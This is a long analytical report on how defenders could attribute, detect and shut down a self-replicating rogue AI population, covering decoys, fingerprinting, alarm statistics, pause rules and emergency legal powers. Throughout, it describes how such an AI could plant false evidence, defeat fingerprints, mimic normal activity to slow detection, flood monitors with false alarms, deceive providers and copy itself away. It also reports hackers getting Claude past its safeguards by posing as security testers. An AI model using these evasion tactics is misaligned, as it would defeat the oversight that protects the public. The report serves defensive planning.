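In the first half, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks have been reported around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, when the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

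During the first half, the participants' preferred strategy depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the spread. The participants saw these strategies as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close technical cooperation.

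They also worried about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about those would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. A government in that position would feel pressure to act forcefully before it knew whom to act against.

The exercise shows how informed people reason in a two-hour discussion, and a government might act differently. The deaths and the attacks on infrastructure also made a hostile state an obvious suspect, whereas a population spreading quietly across rented servers might not provoke the same fears. However, the exercise made the defenders' task easier in one respect, because the organisers told them what was responsible a week into the scenario. A population that doubled every two days would grow about 11-fold in that time, and a real committee might wait much longer for an answer or get the wrong one.

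### Planted evidence

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so people could not print their tickets, and reporters covering the opening ceremony lost their wireless connection. Investigators soon had clues to the attacker's identity, but the clues pointed to several countries.

The security research group Talos reviewed the evidence about who was responsible for Olympic Destroyer. The malware wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as did malware from the Lazarus group, which researchers link to North Korea. But other researchers had already published a description of that routine, so anyone could have imitated it. The firm Intezer found that 18.5% of the code matched a tool used by APT3, a group associated with China, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program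 that anyone can download. Talos concluded that the available evidence was contradictory and warned against attributing attacks from software alone.

The best clue linking Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus was forged. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, known as the Rich header, which lists the tools that built it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in Lazarus malware. But analysts at the security firm Kaspersky reported on its research site, Securelist, that the header did not match the program. The header listed a 1990s version of Microsoft's tools, but the program referred to a component that did not exist at that time. The attackers had actually used the 2010 version and copied the header from a Lazarus file. The analysts also found another copy of the file-wiping component, apparently compiled on the day of the attack,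 with a genuine header. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

Kaspersky's analysts had noticed the matching header within days and distrusted it because it seemed too good to be true. They published their proof on 9 March, four weeks after the attack. SecurityWeek reported that the analysts had also found signs of a group widely believed to work for the Russian state. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

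A rogue AI could plant evidence of this kind too. Public reports describe the habits of many hacking groups in detail, and a language model may have been trained on most of them. When Hugging Face analysed its attackers' log, it had to separate real damage from decoy activity. A false trail to a foreign government would be especially useful to a rogue AI if it made that government and the defenders treat each other as enemies, as the RAND participants might have done. Careful analysts may well see through such a trick, but if that takes four weeks, a population that doubles every few days will have doubled several times.

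### What a model's provider can see

A company that runs the model can much more easily identify who is responsible. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to break into other organisations' systems, and said with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that the hackers got around Claude's safety training by presenting the attack as legitimate security work. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, broke in and extracted data. It did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work without human guidance.

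Any of the roughly thirty targets of the hackers' campaign would have seen mostly Claude's work, and might reasonably have concluded that nobody was in charge. Hugging Face saw something broadly similar in July 2026, when nobody had ordered the attack. The share of the work an AI does is therefore a poor guide to whether a person is directing it. Anthropic could tell that people were directing Claude because the model ran on Anthropic's own service, where the company could see the hackers' instructions as well as Claude's actions.

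Victims and providers thus hold different halves of the evidence. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that a victim sees what an agent does but not which account is behind it, while the provider has the account records but doesn't know which of its many sessions is doing the damage. (There may also be more than one provider. A lone hacker who broke into several Mexican government bodies used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

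They propose that an investigator plant a distinctive code somewhere the agent will read it, such as in a file name on a server under attack, and note when the agent reads it. Providers then search their logs from around that time for the code. In tests where nobody tried to evade the search, this worked every time the code reached the model.

A hostile operator could defeat it by having software rewrite everything before the model reads it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers made from a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a page's layout, purpose and style. With an agent solving hacking challenges, the search found 96% of the marked sessions and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the others. When the attacker knew all the possible features and rewrote any it found, the search still caught 71% of the marked sessions. In a separate set of runs, the rewriting cut the share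 of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

The result is a list of leads for investigators to check. If a provider had 10,000 sessions active in the relevant few minutes, a 3.6% error rate would produce about 360 false leads. But even a long list would have helped greatly in July 2026 if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

This method works only while the model runs on a provider's servers. It could identify a rogue AI that has not yet escaped or that still relies on a company's service, but not a self-sufficient copy, which would leave no provider logs to search.

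### Recognising a model by its behaviour

Defenders can also try to identify a model from the traces it leaves on the machines it attacks. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offer an attacker something valuable, such as passwords, but first require it to name its model and write a few short texts. One service requires a log entry explaining why the caller needs the passwords.

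Agents often gave false names. One running on Grok-4.6 used 41 different names, some in several spellings, over 123 attempts to connect. The researchers resolved most of this confusion by accepting the first name that was neither a placeholder nor an outdated model that agents commonly borrow. When an agent gave no usable name, they compared its writing style with samples from known models. Together, the two methods identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of attacks on two of the decoys. Using style alone, they identified the right model about half the time, compared with 7% for a random guess.

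Pasquini and colleagues then told six models to give a particular false name. The models obeyed in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the name rule fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method did no better, because it accepts any plausible name. Accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Defenders who suspect deception should therefore rely on an agent's writing style and ignore the name it gives.

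Another decoy correctly identified which of four harnesses the attacker was using in 92% of runs. It kept a request waiting for 150 seconds to see when the attacker's software would time out, checked whether that software had hidden parts of a password from the model, and looked for similar signs.

If many organisations ran such decoys, they could compare results and notice the same model and harness recurring. That would help establish whether separate incidents belong to one population, but not conclusively, because both components may be popular downloads and unrelated AIs with the same setup would look much alike. Investigators at Palo Alto Networks, for instance, linked one hacking campaign to the open-weight model DeepSeek and a widely used harness called Hermes Agent, and only because the attacker had accidentally exposed the logs. AIs from the same population could also look different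 from each other. When the closed models in the Palisade tests installed Qwen, for example, parent and offspring would have had different fingerprints.

### Altered open-weight models

Developers can prepare for theft by training a secret fingerprint into a model, usually an odd question to which only that model gives a particular answer. If a suspicious model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy. This would be most valuable for a stolen closed model, because the developer, who knows the model best, could then help with the response.

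Such fingerprints survive some changes to the weights. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept theirs after compression and after fine-tuning (further training on new material). *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) found natural quirks that could serve the same purpose, and used them to recognise about 88% to 97% of the altered descendants of two open-weight models. Other fingerprints are fragile. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one earlier type, and that merging two models quickly removed it too.

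Deliberate evasion is harder for a fingerprint to withstand. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a hostile host with access to the model's weights and completely defeated eight of ten fingerprinting schemes. A rogue copy would have the same access to its own weights. It would also have no reason to answer an investigator's questions, so defenders would probably need to seize a machine running it before they could test it.

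Even a perfect match to a known model would help little if the model were open-weight. Defenders who learned that a copy was a modified Qwen would know something about its abilities and the hardware it needs, and they might find weaknesses by running the same model themselves. They would still not know who had modified it or where the other copies were, and the company that released Qwen could not switch any of them off.

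Agent identifiers are credentials that show who is responsible for a legitimate agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described proposals for verifiable digital identities and records of each agent's permissions, but judged it too early to know whether they would work at scale. A rogue AI would not register itself, but if most honest agents had identifiers, defenders could rule them out and concentrate on the rest. A rogue AI might respond by stealing an identity, and there could be many to steal. A badly configured Moltbook database exposed 1.5 million of its agents' access tokens.

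### Can containment go ahead anyway?

One reply is that defenders could stop the copies first and investigate later, just as firefighters can put out a fire without knowing who started it.

Defenders are clearly right to secure their own machines before they know who is attacking them. Hugging Face closed the hole its attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords without knowing which model it was up against. The same steps would have made sense against a foreign spy, a criminal or a rogue AI. For attribution, defenders should only have to save a copy of the evidence before they wipe anything. Preserved files led OpenAI to Hugging Face.

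The RAND participants looked for other measures that would be right whoever was responsible, and called them "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Strengthening defences fits the description well, but isolating a data center is more doubtful, because the center usually belongs to someone else and serves many innocent customers.

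When the machine belongs to someone else, defenders need the owner's help, and the owner will want a reason. The location of the copy is often enough. A hosting company that receives an address, a time and a log of the attack can check its machine and disconnect it without knowing which model is involved or who is to blame. But if the owner is the attacker, the request alerts them, and if the machine is only a relay, as the application on Modal was, disconnecting it leaves the copy running.

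Overwhelming early action would depend heavily on disabling machines, many of which could be abroad. Besides the legal limits on acting in another country, a government that sees foreigners disabling its servers may take this as an attack, particularly if the two countries are already in a crisis. Asking for its help first would avoid that danger, but would be a mistake if that government was behind the operation. For this reason, the RAND participants wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. Either government could then use it to deny responsibility, but the other would have little reason to believe the denial without evidence about the model and where it was running.

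## How sure must defenders be before they act?

Defenders who wait until they know exactly what they face may act too late, but if they act on every suspicion, they will mostly harm innocent people. How much doubt they can accept depends mainly on how much harm a mistaken response would do.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a cloud provider checks a million customer accounts every day, and a rogue AI controls one of them. The provider's detector flags a rogue account 99% of the time and wrongly flags an innocent one 0.01% of the time. On an average day, the detector raises about 100 false alarms and one true one, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the detector is right about 99.99% of the accounts it checks.

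People often judge an alarm by the quality of the detector and forget how rare its target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to computer security, using the example of a small network that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only 2% of them would be real. In published tests of actual detectors, Axelsson found several with false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

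Those tests date from the 1990s, and a company monitoring its own AI agents can now do better. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, so the example's 0.01% is realistic.

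The assumed 99% sensitivity is probably too high. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. If the provider's detector caught 50% of rogue accounts instead of 99%, about 1 alarm in 200 would be real, and the detector would miss the rogue account on half of all days.

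A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an independent detector of the same quality also flagged an account, the probability that the account was rogue would rise from 1% to 99%. But innocent accounts that look suspicious in one way often look suspicious in others. A security firm testing a client's defences, for instance, behaves like an attacker on almost any measure. If the second detector also flagged a tenth of the first one's false alarms, the probability would rise only to about 9%.

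Replication also makes each alarm more likely to be real. Once the rogue AI controlled about 100 accounts, half of the provider's alarms would be real. If it started with one account and doubled every two days, it would reach that point in 13 days. By then, though, defenders would have a hundred times as many copies to stop.

### When is it worth acting on an alarm?

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of acting wrongly, and L the loss that acting in time prevents, after subtracting what the action itself costs. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the alarm may be false. Doing nothing carries an expected cost of p × L, because it may be real. Acting is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which happens when p is above

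p* = C/(C + L).

If L is $50 billion, a cutoff that would cost $5 billion if it were a mistake requires about 9% confidence. A pause that would cost $1 million requires only 0.002%, or one chance in 50,000. These amounts are illustrative, since nobody knows what a rogue AI population would cost.

| Cost of acting wrongly | L = $5 billion | L = $50 billion | L = $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
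| $500 million | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Whether early action is justified therefore depends on the measure as well as the evidence. A single alarm from the provider's detector, which has a 1% chance of being real, would easily justify the million-dollar pause, but if L is $50 billion, it would not come close to justifying the $5 billion cutoff.

The formula treats each alarm as a single decision, but the costs of repeated responses add up. The example also assumed that one account really was rogue. No rogue AI population is known to have existed, so on most days there are presumably no rogue accounts to find. The detector would still raise 100 false alarms a day, or 50,000 in 500 days. Pausing for each one would cost $50 billion even at $1 million per pause, so the pauses would cost more than they saved if a rogue AI appeared less often than about once every 500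 days. At $10,000 per pause, the policy would break even with one rogue AI every 137 years. Reducing the cost of pauses may therefore be as valuable as improving detectors.

People also disagree widely about L. Someone who thinks a rogue AI could destroy humanity may set it so high that almost any alarm justifies almost any response, while someone who expects a large cleanup bill would rarely approve more than a pause. L also depends on how likely the response is to work. If a $5 billion cutoff had a 50% chance of stopping the population, the expected benefit would halve and the required confidence would rise from 9% to about 17%.

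Some harm, such as a death in a hospital that has lost its computers, is hard to reverse or express in dollars. A mistaken cutoff also makes people less willing to cooperate with the next one, and C leaves out that loss of trust unless someone adds it.

Finally, the formula compares acting now with never acting, but defenders can usually investigate a little longer first. Suppose another hour of work would expose half of all false alarms. If the population doubles every two days and the damage grows in proportion, waiting that hour adds about 1.5% to the $50 billion loss, or roughly $730 million. If the cutoff would cost $5 billion, the hour would be worth taking unless defenders were already about 77% sure the alarm was real. They would have far less reason to wait if the population doubled every hour.

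### How much time does certainty cost?

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. In the typical case, a factory machine drifts out of adjustment at an unknown moment. An inspector who sees only noisy measurements wants to stop the machine soon after the drift begins, but rarely stop it while it is working properly. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, credit Shiryaev with the solution when the change is equally likely to begin in any period. The inspector should stop the machine as soon as the probability that the change has begun passes a fixed level.

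*Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) covers the case where nobody knows how likely a change is, which is closer to the position of anyone looking for a rogue AI. Lorden limits how often false alarms may occur, then seeks the shortest average delay in the worst case. A method called CUSUM comes close to that shortest delay when false alarms are rare. It keeps a running score that rises when an observation looks more like the changed state and falls when it looks more like the normal one. The score never drops below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a set height.

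The mean delay is roughly

ln(g)/D,

where g is the mean time between false alarms and D is the information gained per hour once the change has happened. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each observation adds D units on average, and the detector needs ln(g) units before it can sound the alarm without breaking its limit on false alarms. D measures how much the new behaviour differs from the old. If D is 0.5 per hour, an average hour of evidence multiplies the odds of a change by about 1.65.

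At that rate, defenders who accept one false alarm a month can detect a rogue AI in about 13 hours, while those who accept only one in ten years need about 23. The stricter standard reduces false alarms by a factor of 120 but adds less than ten hours, because detection time depends on g only through its logarithm. A population that doubles every two days would grow by about 15% in the extra time, which is worth accepting if the response is an expensive cutoff. If the population doubled every hour, it would grow more than 700-fold in that time, and defenders would do better to accept the monthly false alarm.

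Faint signals are a more serious problem than strict limits on false alarms, because the formula divides by D itself. Halving D doubles the delay from 13 hours to 26. Tightening the false-alarm limit would add as much delay only if defenders allowed no more than one every 61 years. With a limit of one false alarm in ten years, the delay would grow from 23 hours to about nine and a half days if D fell to 0.05.

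A rogue AI could lower D by imitating normal activity. It might use a stolen GPU only when the owner usually does, or copy its weights slowly enough to resemble a routine backup. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analysed an intruder who knows how many false alarms the defenders will tolerate and adjusts its behaviour to match. Lorden's formula no longer holds in this case, because the intruder can make the delay grow in proportion to g rather than to the logarithm of g. Defenders who demanded 120 times fewer false alarms could then wait about 120 times as long to detect the intruder.

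To stay that well hidden, the intruder has to behave almost normally, which limits the damage it can do each day. A rogue AI that hid this way would probably have to copy itself slowly. Defenders can also combine faint signals from many machines. If each of 100 infected machines yields 0.005 units of information an hour and the signals are independent, together they yield 0.5 units an hour. But somebody has to collect the data in one place, and the machines may have 100 owners.

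### McAfee's faulty update

On 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee sent its corporate customers an update meant to catch a Windows virus. On computers running one version of Windows XP, McAfee's software mistook svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, for the virus and quarantined it, and the machines shut down (Microsoft, *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, 2010).

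Many of the computers then restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. Bruneau (2010) noted in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that the tool that companies used to distribute McAfee's updates had apparently spread the error faster, but could not reverse it on machines that had gone offline. Technicians therefore had to go from computer to computer.

McAfee said the update affected 0.5% of its corporate customers. Deccan Herald reported that it had affected thousands of computers and possibly hundreds of thousands. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries. Kentucky state police told officers to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. Reed (2010) reported in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* that about 8,000 of the health system's 25,000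 computers went offline, although the university said enough others kept working to protect patient care.

McAfee itself lost fairly little. RTTNews' *McAfee Q2 Profit Up 38%, Tops Estimate; Guides Q3* gives the effect on revenue for April to June 2010 as $6.12 million, or about 1.2%. The company also offered to reimburse reasonable repair costs, but the hospitals and their patients bore much of the harm. A defender who counts only its own losses will set C too low and act too readily.

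The case also shows a weakness in the calculation for the cloud provider, which assumed that false alarms would be isolated accidents. McAfee's software made the same mistake on every computer with a particular configuration, all on one morning. A coordinated strike against a rogue AI could fail in the same way if everyone used the same description to identify copies and it also matched a popular piece of legitimate software.

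Testing the response on a few machines first would catch many such errors. In Prince (2010), *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, the Gartner analyst John Pescatore recommends waiting a few hours to see whether anyone else reports problems. Another expert objects that every delay leaves machines exposed to the newest viruses. An AI population that doubles every two days would grow by about 4% during a three-hour trial, which seems acceptable to avoid a mistake on this scale.

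### Alarm fatigue and provoked alarms

People who receive many false alarms stop taking them seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most people lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false, well below the 99% in the cloud provider's case.

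Intruders can exploit false alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one. A rogue AI could also create false alarms itself, for example by making harmless accounts behave suspiciously. If it raised the provider's false alarms from 100 to 1,000 a day, only about 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real. With L at $50 billion, the most that defenders should risk on a single alarm would fall from about $500 million to $50 million. If they made the detector stricter to reduce false alarms, they would take longer to notice a real copy.

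A rogue AI could also provoke false alarms to trick defenders into cutting off their own users. After two or three expensive mistakes, the people in charge might refuse to approve another cutoff even with good evidence. There is no public record of an AI trying this, but criminals have exploited the confusion after a false alarm. In the days after McAfee's error, the security firm ESET found that 11 of the top 20 results of one Google search about the problem led to malicious sites.

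*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector pointless. Under its policies, defenders wait for a set time before responding. The wait gives them a chance to gather more evidence, but an intruder who knows how long it lasts can try to finish before it ends.

### Pausing by default

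Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff need hardly any confidence that an alert is real before they act, because a pause does little harm. When the company's monitoring system raises a severe alert, it pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule makes sense because C is small. Pausing a test wastes some computing time and annoys the researchers, but they can usually restart it. Staff therefore need a good reason to let a test continue, and can stop it without first establishing that something dangerous is happening, which can take days.

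Under the 30-minute rule, the responders who let the run continue in June 2026 would have had to prove first that the agents' activity was harmless. A careful check should have shown that it wasn't, since the agents had already taken over a server. But the rule helps only if the system classes an alert as severe. The June alert came from an ordinary security tool, while OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning.

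A thousand moderate alerts in five months is fewer than seven a day, and at that rate OpenAI could probably pause work for every one. But those alerts came from monitoring coding work. The company is extending its monitoring to training runs and tests, where models attempt stranger things and may set off many more alerts. Staff who have to pause important work every day will be tempted to clear alerts too quickly.

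The 30 minutes begin only after staff are notified, which OpenAI aims to do within half an hour of concerning activity coming to light, so an agent could continue for about an hour in all. The company is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page. According to Axios, OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Automation would save time but would also remove the person who might notice that the system was making the same mistake everywhere, as McAfee's software did. OpenAI can accept that risk more easily than most, because it would mainly be interrupting its own experiments.

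### Why the rule does not extend to strangers' systems

Pausing an experiment does little damage, but suspending a cloud customer could do far more. If the provider in the example suspended every suspicious customer until somebody proved the alarm false, 100 false alarms a day would lead it to suspend up to 36,500 innocent customers a year, or nearly 4% of the total.

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other people's software. Railway had more than three million users and around 10 million services, interfaces and databases, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). Google had suspended the account by mistake, according to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). The suspension took down Railway's systems at Google, and the outage spread to services it ran elsewhere as stored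 directions for reaching them expired.

Google restored access to the account within seven minutes of receiving an emergency request, but webhosting.today (2026) reports that Railway was offline for about eight hours because restarting everything took most of the night. The effects of the suspension were harder to reverse than the suspension itself. InfoQ (2026) quotes a customer who had made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud because of the outage and earlier problems with Railway. InfoQ also reports that Google did not publicly explain the suspension, which Railway described as part of an automated action affecting many accounts.

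OpenAI's staff can also check an alert much more easily than a provider can. They know what a test is for, can read the model's reasoning and can ask the researcher who started it. A provider sees a customer's network traffic and bills but may not know what the customer's software is supposed to do. Thirty minutes would rarely be enough to find out, especially if the customer was asleep in another time zone. If providers had to suspend every flagged customer who wasn't proven innocent in that time, they would therefore suspend almost everyone the detector flagged.

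The provider could phone the customer before suspending an account. Google restored Railway's access within seven minutes of the company's complaint, so a call beforehand might well have prevented the outage. But if a rogue AI controlled the account, it might answer the call itself, offer a plausible explanation and start moving its copies elsewhere. A provider could reduce that risk by blocking the account from renting new machines or sending out large files while it checked, and leaving the customer's existing services running. These limits would still interrupt some legitimate work, but the provider would need much less confidence to impose them than to suspend the account fully.

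## Who has the authority to switch the machines off?

The quickest way to stop a copy on a rented machine is for the provider to suspend the account. The provider doesn't need permission from a judge or minister, because its contract with the customer already allows suspension. Amazon's standard cloud terms, for instance, allow immediate suspension if a customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else.

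*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined who halts harmful AI systems in practice, using 1,213 incidents from a public database. In about 80% of them, nothing halted the system. Of the other 241, companies stepped in for 110, mostly by withdrawing their own product. Courts and government agencies together accounted for 99, and automatic safeguards for 32. A platform or cloud provider cut off somebody else's system in only 34 cases, though defenders would need providers to do this against a self-replicating rogue AI. The database understates how often systems are stopped, because stops that quietly prevent harm seldom make the news.

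Cloud providers have good reasons to hesitate before suspending an account. Most suspected customers are innocent, and an account the AI is using may belong to someone whose password it stole. The same account may also hold a hospital's records. A provider that wrongly suspends a customer loses business and may face a lawsuit, while most of the harm from leaving a rogue AI running falls on other people. A provider that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to act too late, which is the opposite of McAfee's error in 2010.

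Some companies also know very little about the machines in their buildings. In a colocation data center, customers install their own computers and pay for space, power, cooling and a network connection. The operator can't look inside those computers to investigate a complaint. It can only disconnect them, and may have to disconnect a customer's whole rack.

### An agent on leased hardware

Colgan and colleagues imagine a hacking agent that feeds its own firm false logs and runs on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The licence for the underlying model limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no means of stopping the finished agent. The agent has opened new accounts using the firm's verified billing details, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It extracts payments, disguised as consulting fees, from victims that include hospitals and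 utilities.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if no company acts voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown in the United States is through the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order can last 14 days. But government lawyers must find a legal claim that fits, name a defendant who controls the machines and show that serious harm is imminent. They would need to know where the agent is running and have evidence of what it is doing, and gathering that information may take much longer than getting the order signed. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) points out that the agent might use the delay to copy itself to another site.

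Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which a power shutdown order could fail. One is that officials cannot find the hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could host a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the places that could have produced it. Legal and institutional uncertainties can also delay an order, because electricity grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away.

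Another obstacle is backup power. Data centers are designed to keep running when they lose their grid connection, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which they did. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, about 60 data centers switched to their own supplies almost at once, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. A typical site has batteries for the first minutes and enough diesel for a day or two, with contracts for more. If officials only cut the grid connection, a rogue AI population that doubled every two days could double before a site used up its first tank of diesel.

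US officials have asked data centers to leave the grid and use backup generators, to free electricity for air conditioning on the East Coast (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order that October authorized a power distributor to move large customers onto backup supplies if needed to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Under both measures, the computers are expected to keep working. To stop a rogue AI, officials would also have to order somebody to turn off the generators, and that person would probably work for the data center.

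Some data centers barely depend on the grid. xAI built gas turbines to power one of its sites, and opponents sued over them. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case on the company's side and that the Pentagon called the data center critical to national security. In an emergency at such a site, one part of the government might try to shut down computers that another part relies on.

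A sudden disconnection can also disturb other customers' electricity. 404 Media reported that lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when one data center dropped off PJM, a grid that serves 67 million customers. An engineer given an unusual order to disconnect a large site would have reason to ask questions before obeying.

### Which emergency laws might apply?

The US government has broad emergency powers over electricity, communications, trade and industry. Officials could try to use several of them against a rogue AI, but Congress created them all for other purposes.

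| Law | What it allows | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Energy Secretary can order companies to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency | It exists to keep power flowing |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The Energy Secretary can order measures to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency | The threat must be to the grid itself |
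| Communications Act, section 706 | The president can close communications facilities in war or under threat of war | Nobody has tested it on the modern internet |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block transactions to counter a foreign threat | A rogue AI may have started in the United States |
| Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department can restrict exports of technology | It controls who receives a technology, and a rogue AI does not apply for a licence |
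| Defense Production Act | The president can direct private industry for national defence | It is designed to make companies produce things |

*The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) discusses a recent section 202(c) order that made a Michigan utility keep open a 63-year-old coal plant it had been about to close. To use the section to switch off the machines, lawyers would have to argue that a power to keep a plant running also covers cutting off one of its customers, and a court might well disagree.

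The Defense Production Act has a similar weakness. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training runs, so it can apply to the industry. But Lawfare notes that its main powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories and fit awkwardly with a dispute over AI safeguards. Congress had last extended the act only through September 2026.

The government used one of these laws to shut down AI models in June 2026. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026)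 describes this as a de facto global shutdown. According to a news headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The government issued the order because of a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, which Anthropic considered narrow and already known. War on the Rocks reports that one of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. It is unsettled whether export law covers a foreigner who uses a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. Anthropic restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter against the method. The two sides settled the matter in private letters, and Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticises the lack of a published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government.

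This is probably the fastest shutdown a government has imposed on an AI company, and it shows that doubtful legal authority need not delay a shutdown. But it worked because one company controlled both models and chose to comply before arguing. If some copies of Fable 5 had been running on stolen servers, the same letter would have taken the legitimate version off the market and left those copies running.

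### Removing malware with a warrant

American police already have one way to act on thousands of computers without asking each owner. Since a 2016 change to the federal rules, one judge can authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI has used such warrants to delete malicious software.

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March. Many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds had not when a court in Texas approved the FBI's plan on 9 April, 38 days after the disclosure. The FBI connected to each web shell and sent a command that made the server delete it. The Justice Department announced the result on 13 April. The FBI did not repair the flaws or look for other malware, so owners who did nothing remained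 vulnerable to a new attack.

The operation against PlugX, a program that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to spy on victims' computers, took longer. The security company Sekoia took over the server that controlled one version of the program in September 2023, and Sekoia and French police found a way to make that version delete itself. The FBI obtained the first of nine US warrants about 11 months after the takeover, in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed the program from 4,258 computers in the United States.

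These operations show that a court will approve action on machines whose owners have done nothing wrong. They also suggest that the legal step can be fairly short, since the FBI finished its work on the Exchange servers within days of getting the warrant. In both operations, however, the FBI was removing infections that remained after other efforts, and their number was not doubling every few days. In an emergency, prosecutors would surely apply for a warrant sooner.

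A rogue AI would be harder to delete than the web shells or PlugX. The web shells accepted commands from anyone with the right password, and PlugX contained its own removal function. A copy of a rogue AI would probably have neither feature, so the FBI might have to break into the machine through the same vulnerability the AI had used, if the AI had not fixed it. The copy could also notice the attempt and move. Both sets of warrants also covered only computers in the United States.

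### What the new AI laws add

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop something. Three of these apply to an AI system that is already running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's law on AI. None of the 40 covers the servers the system runs on, their chips or the power supply.

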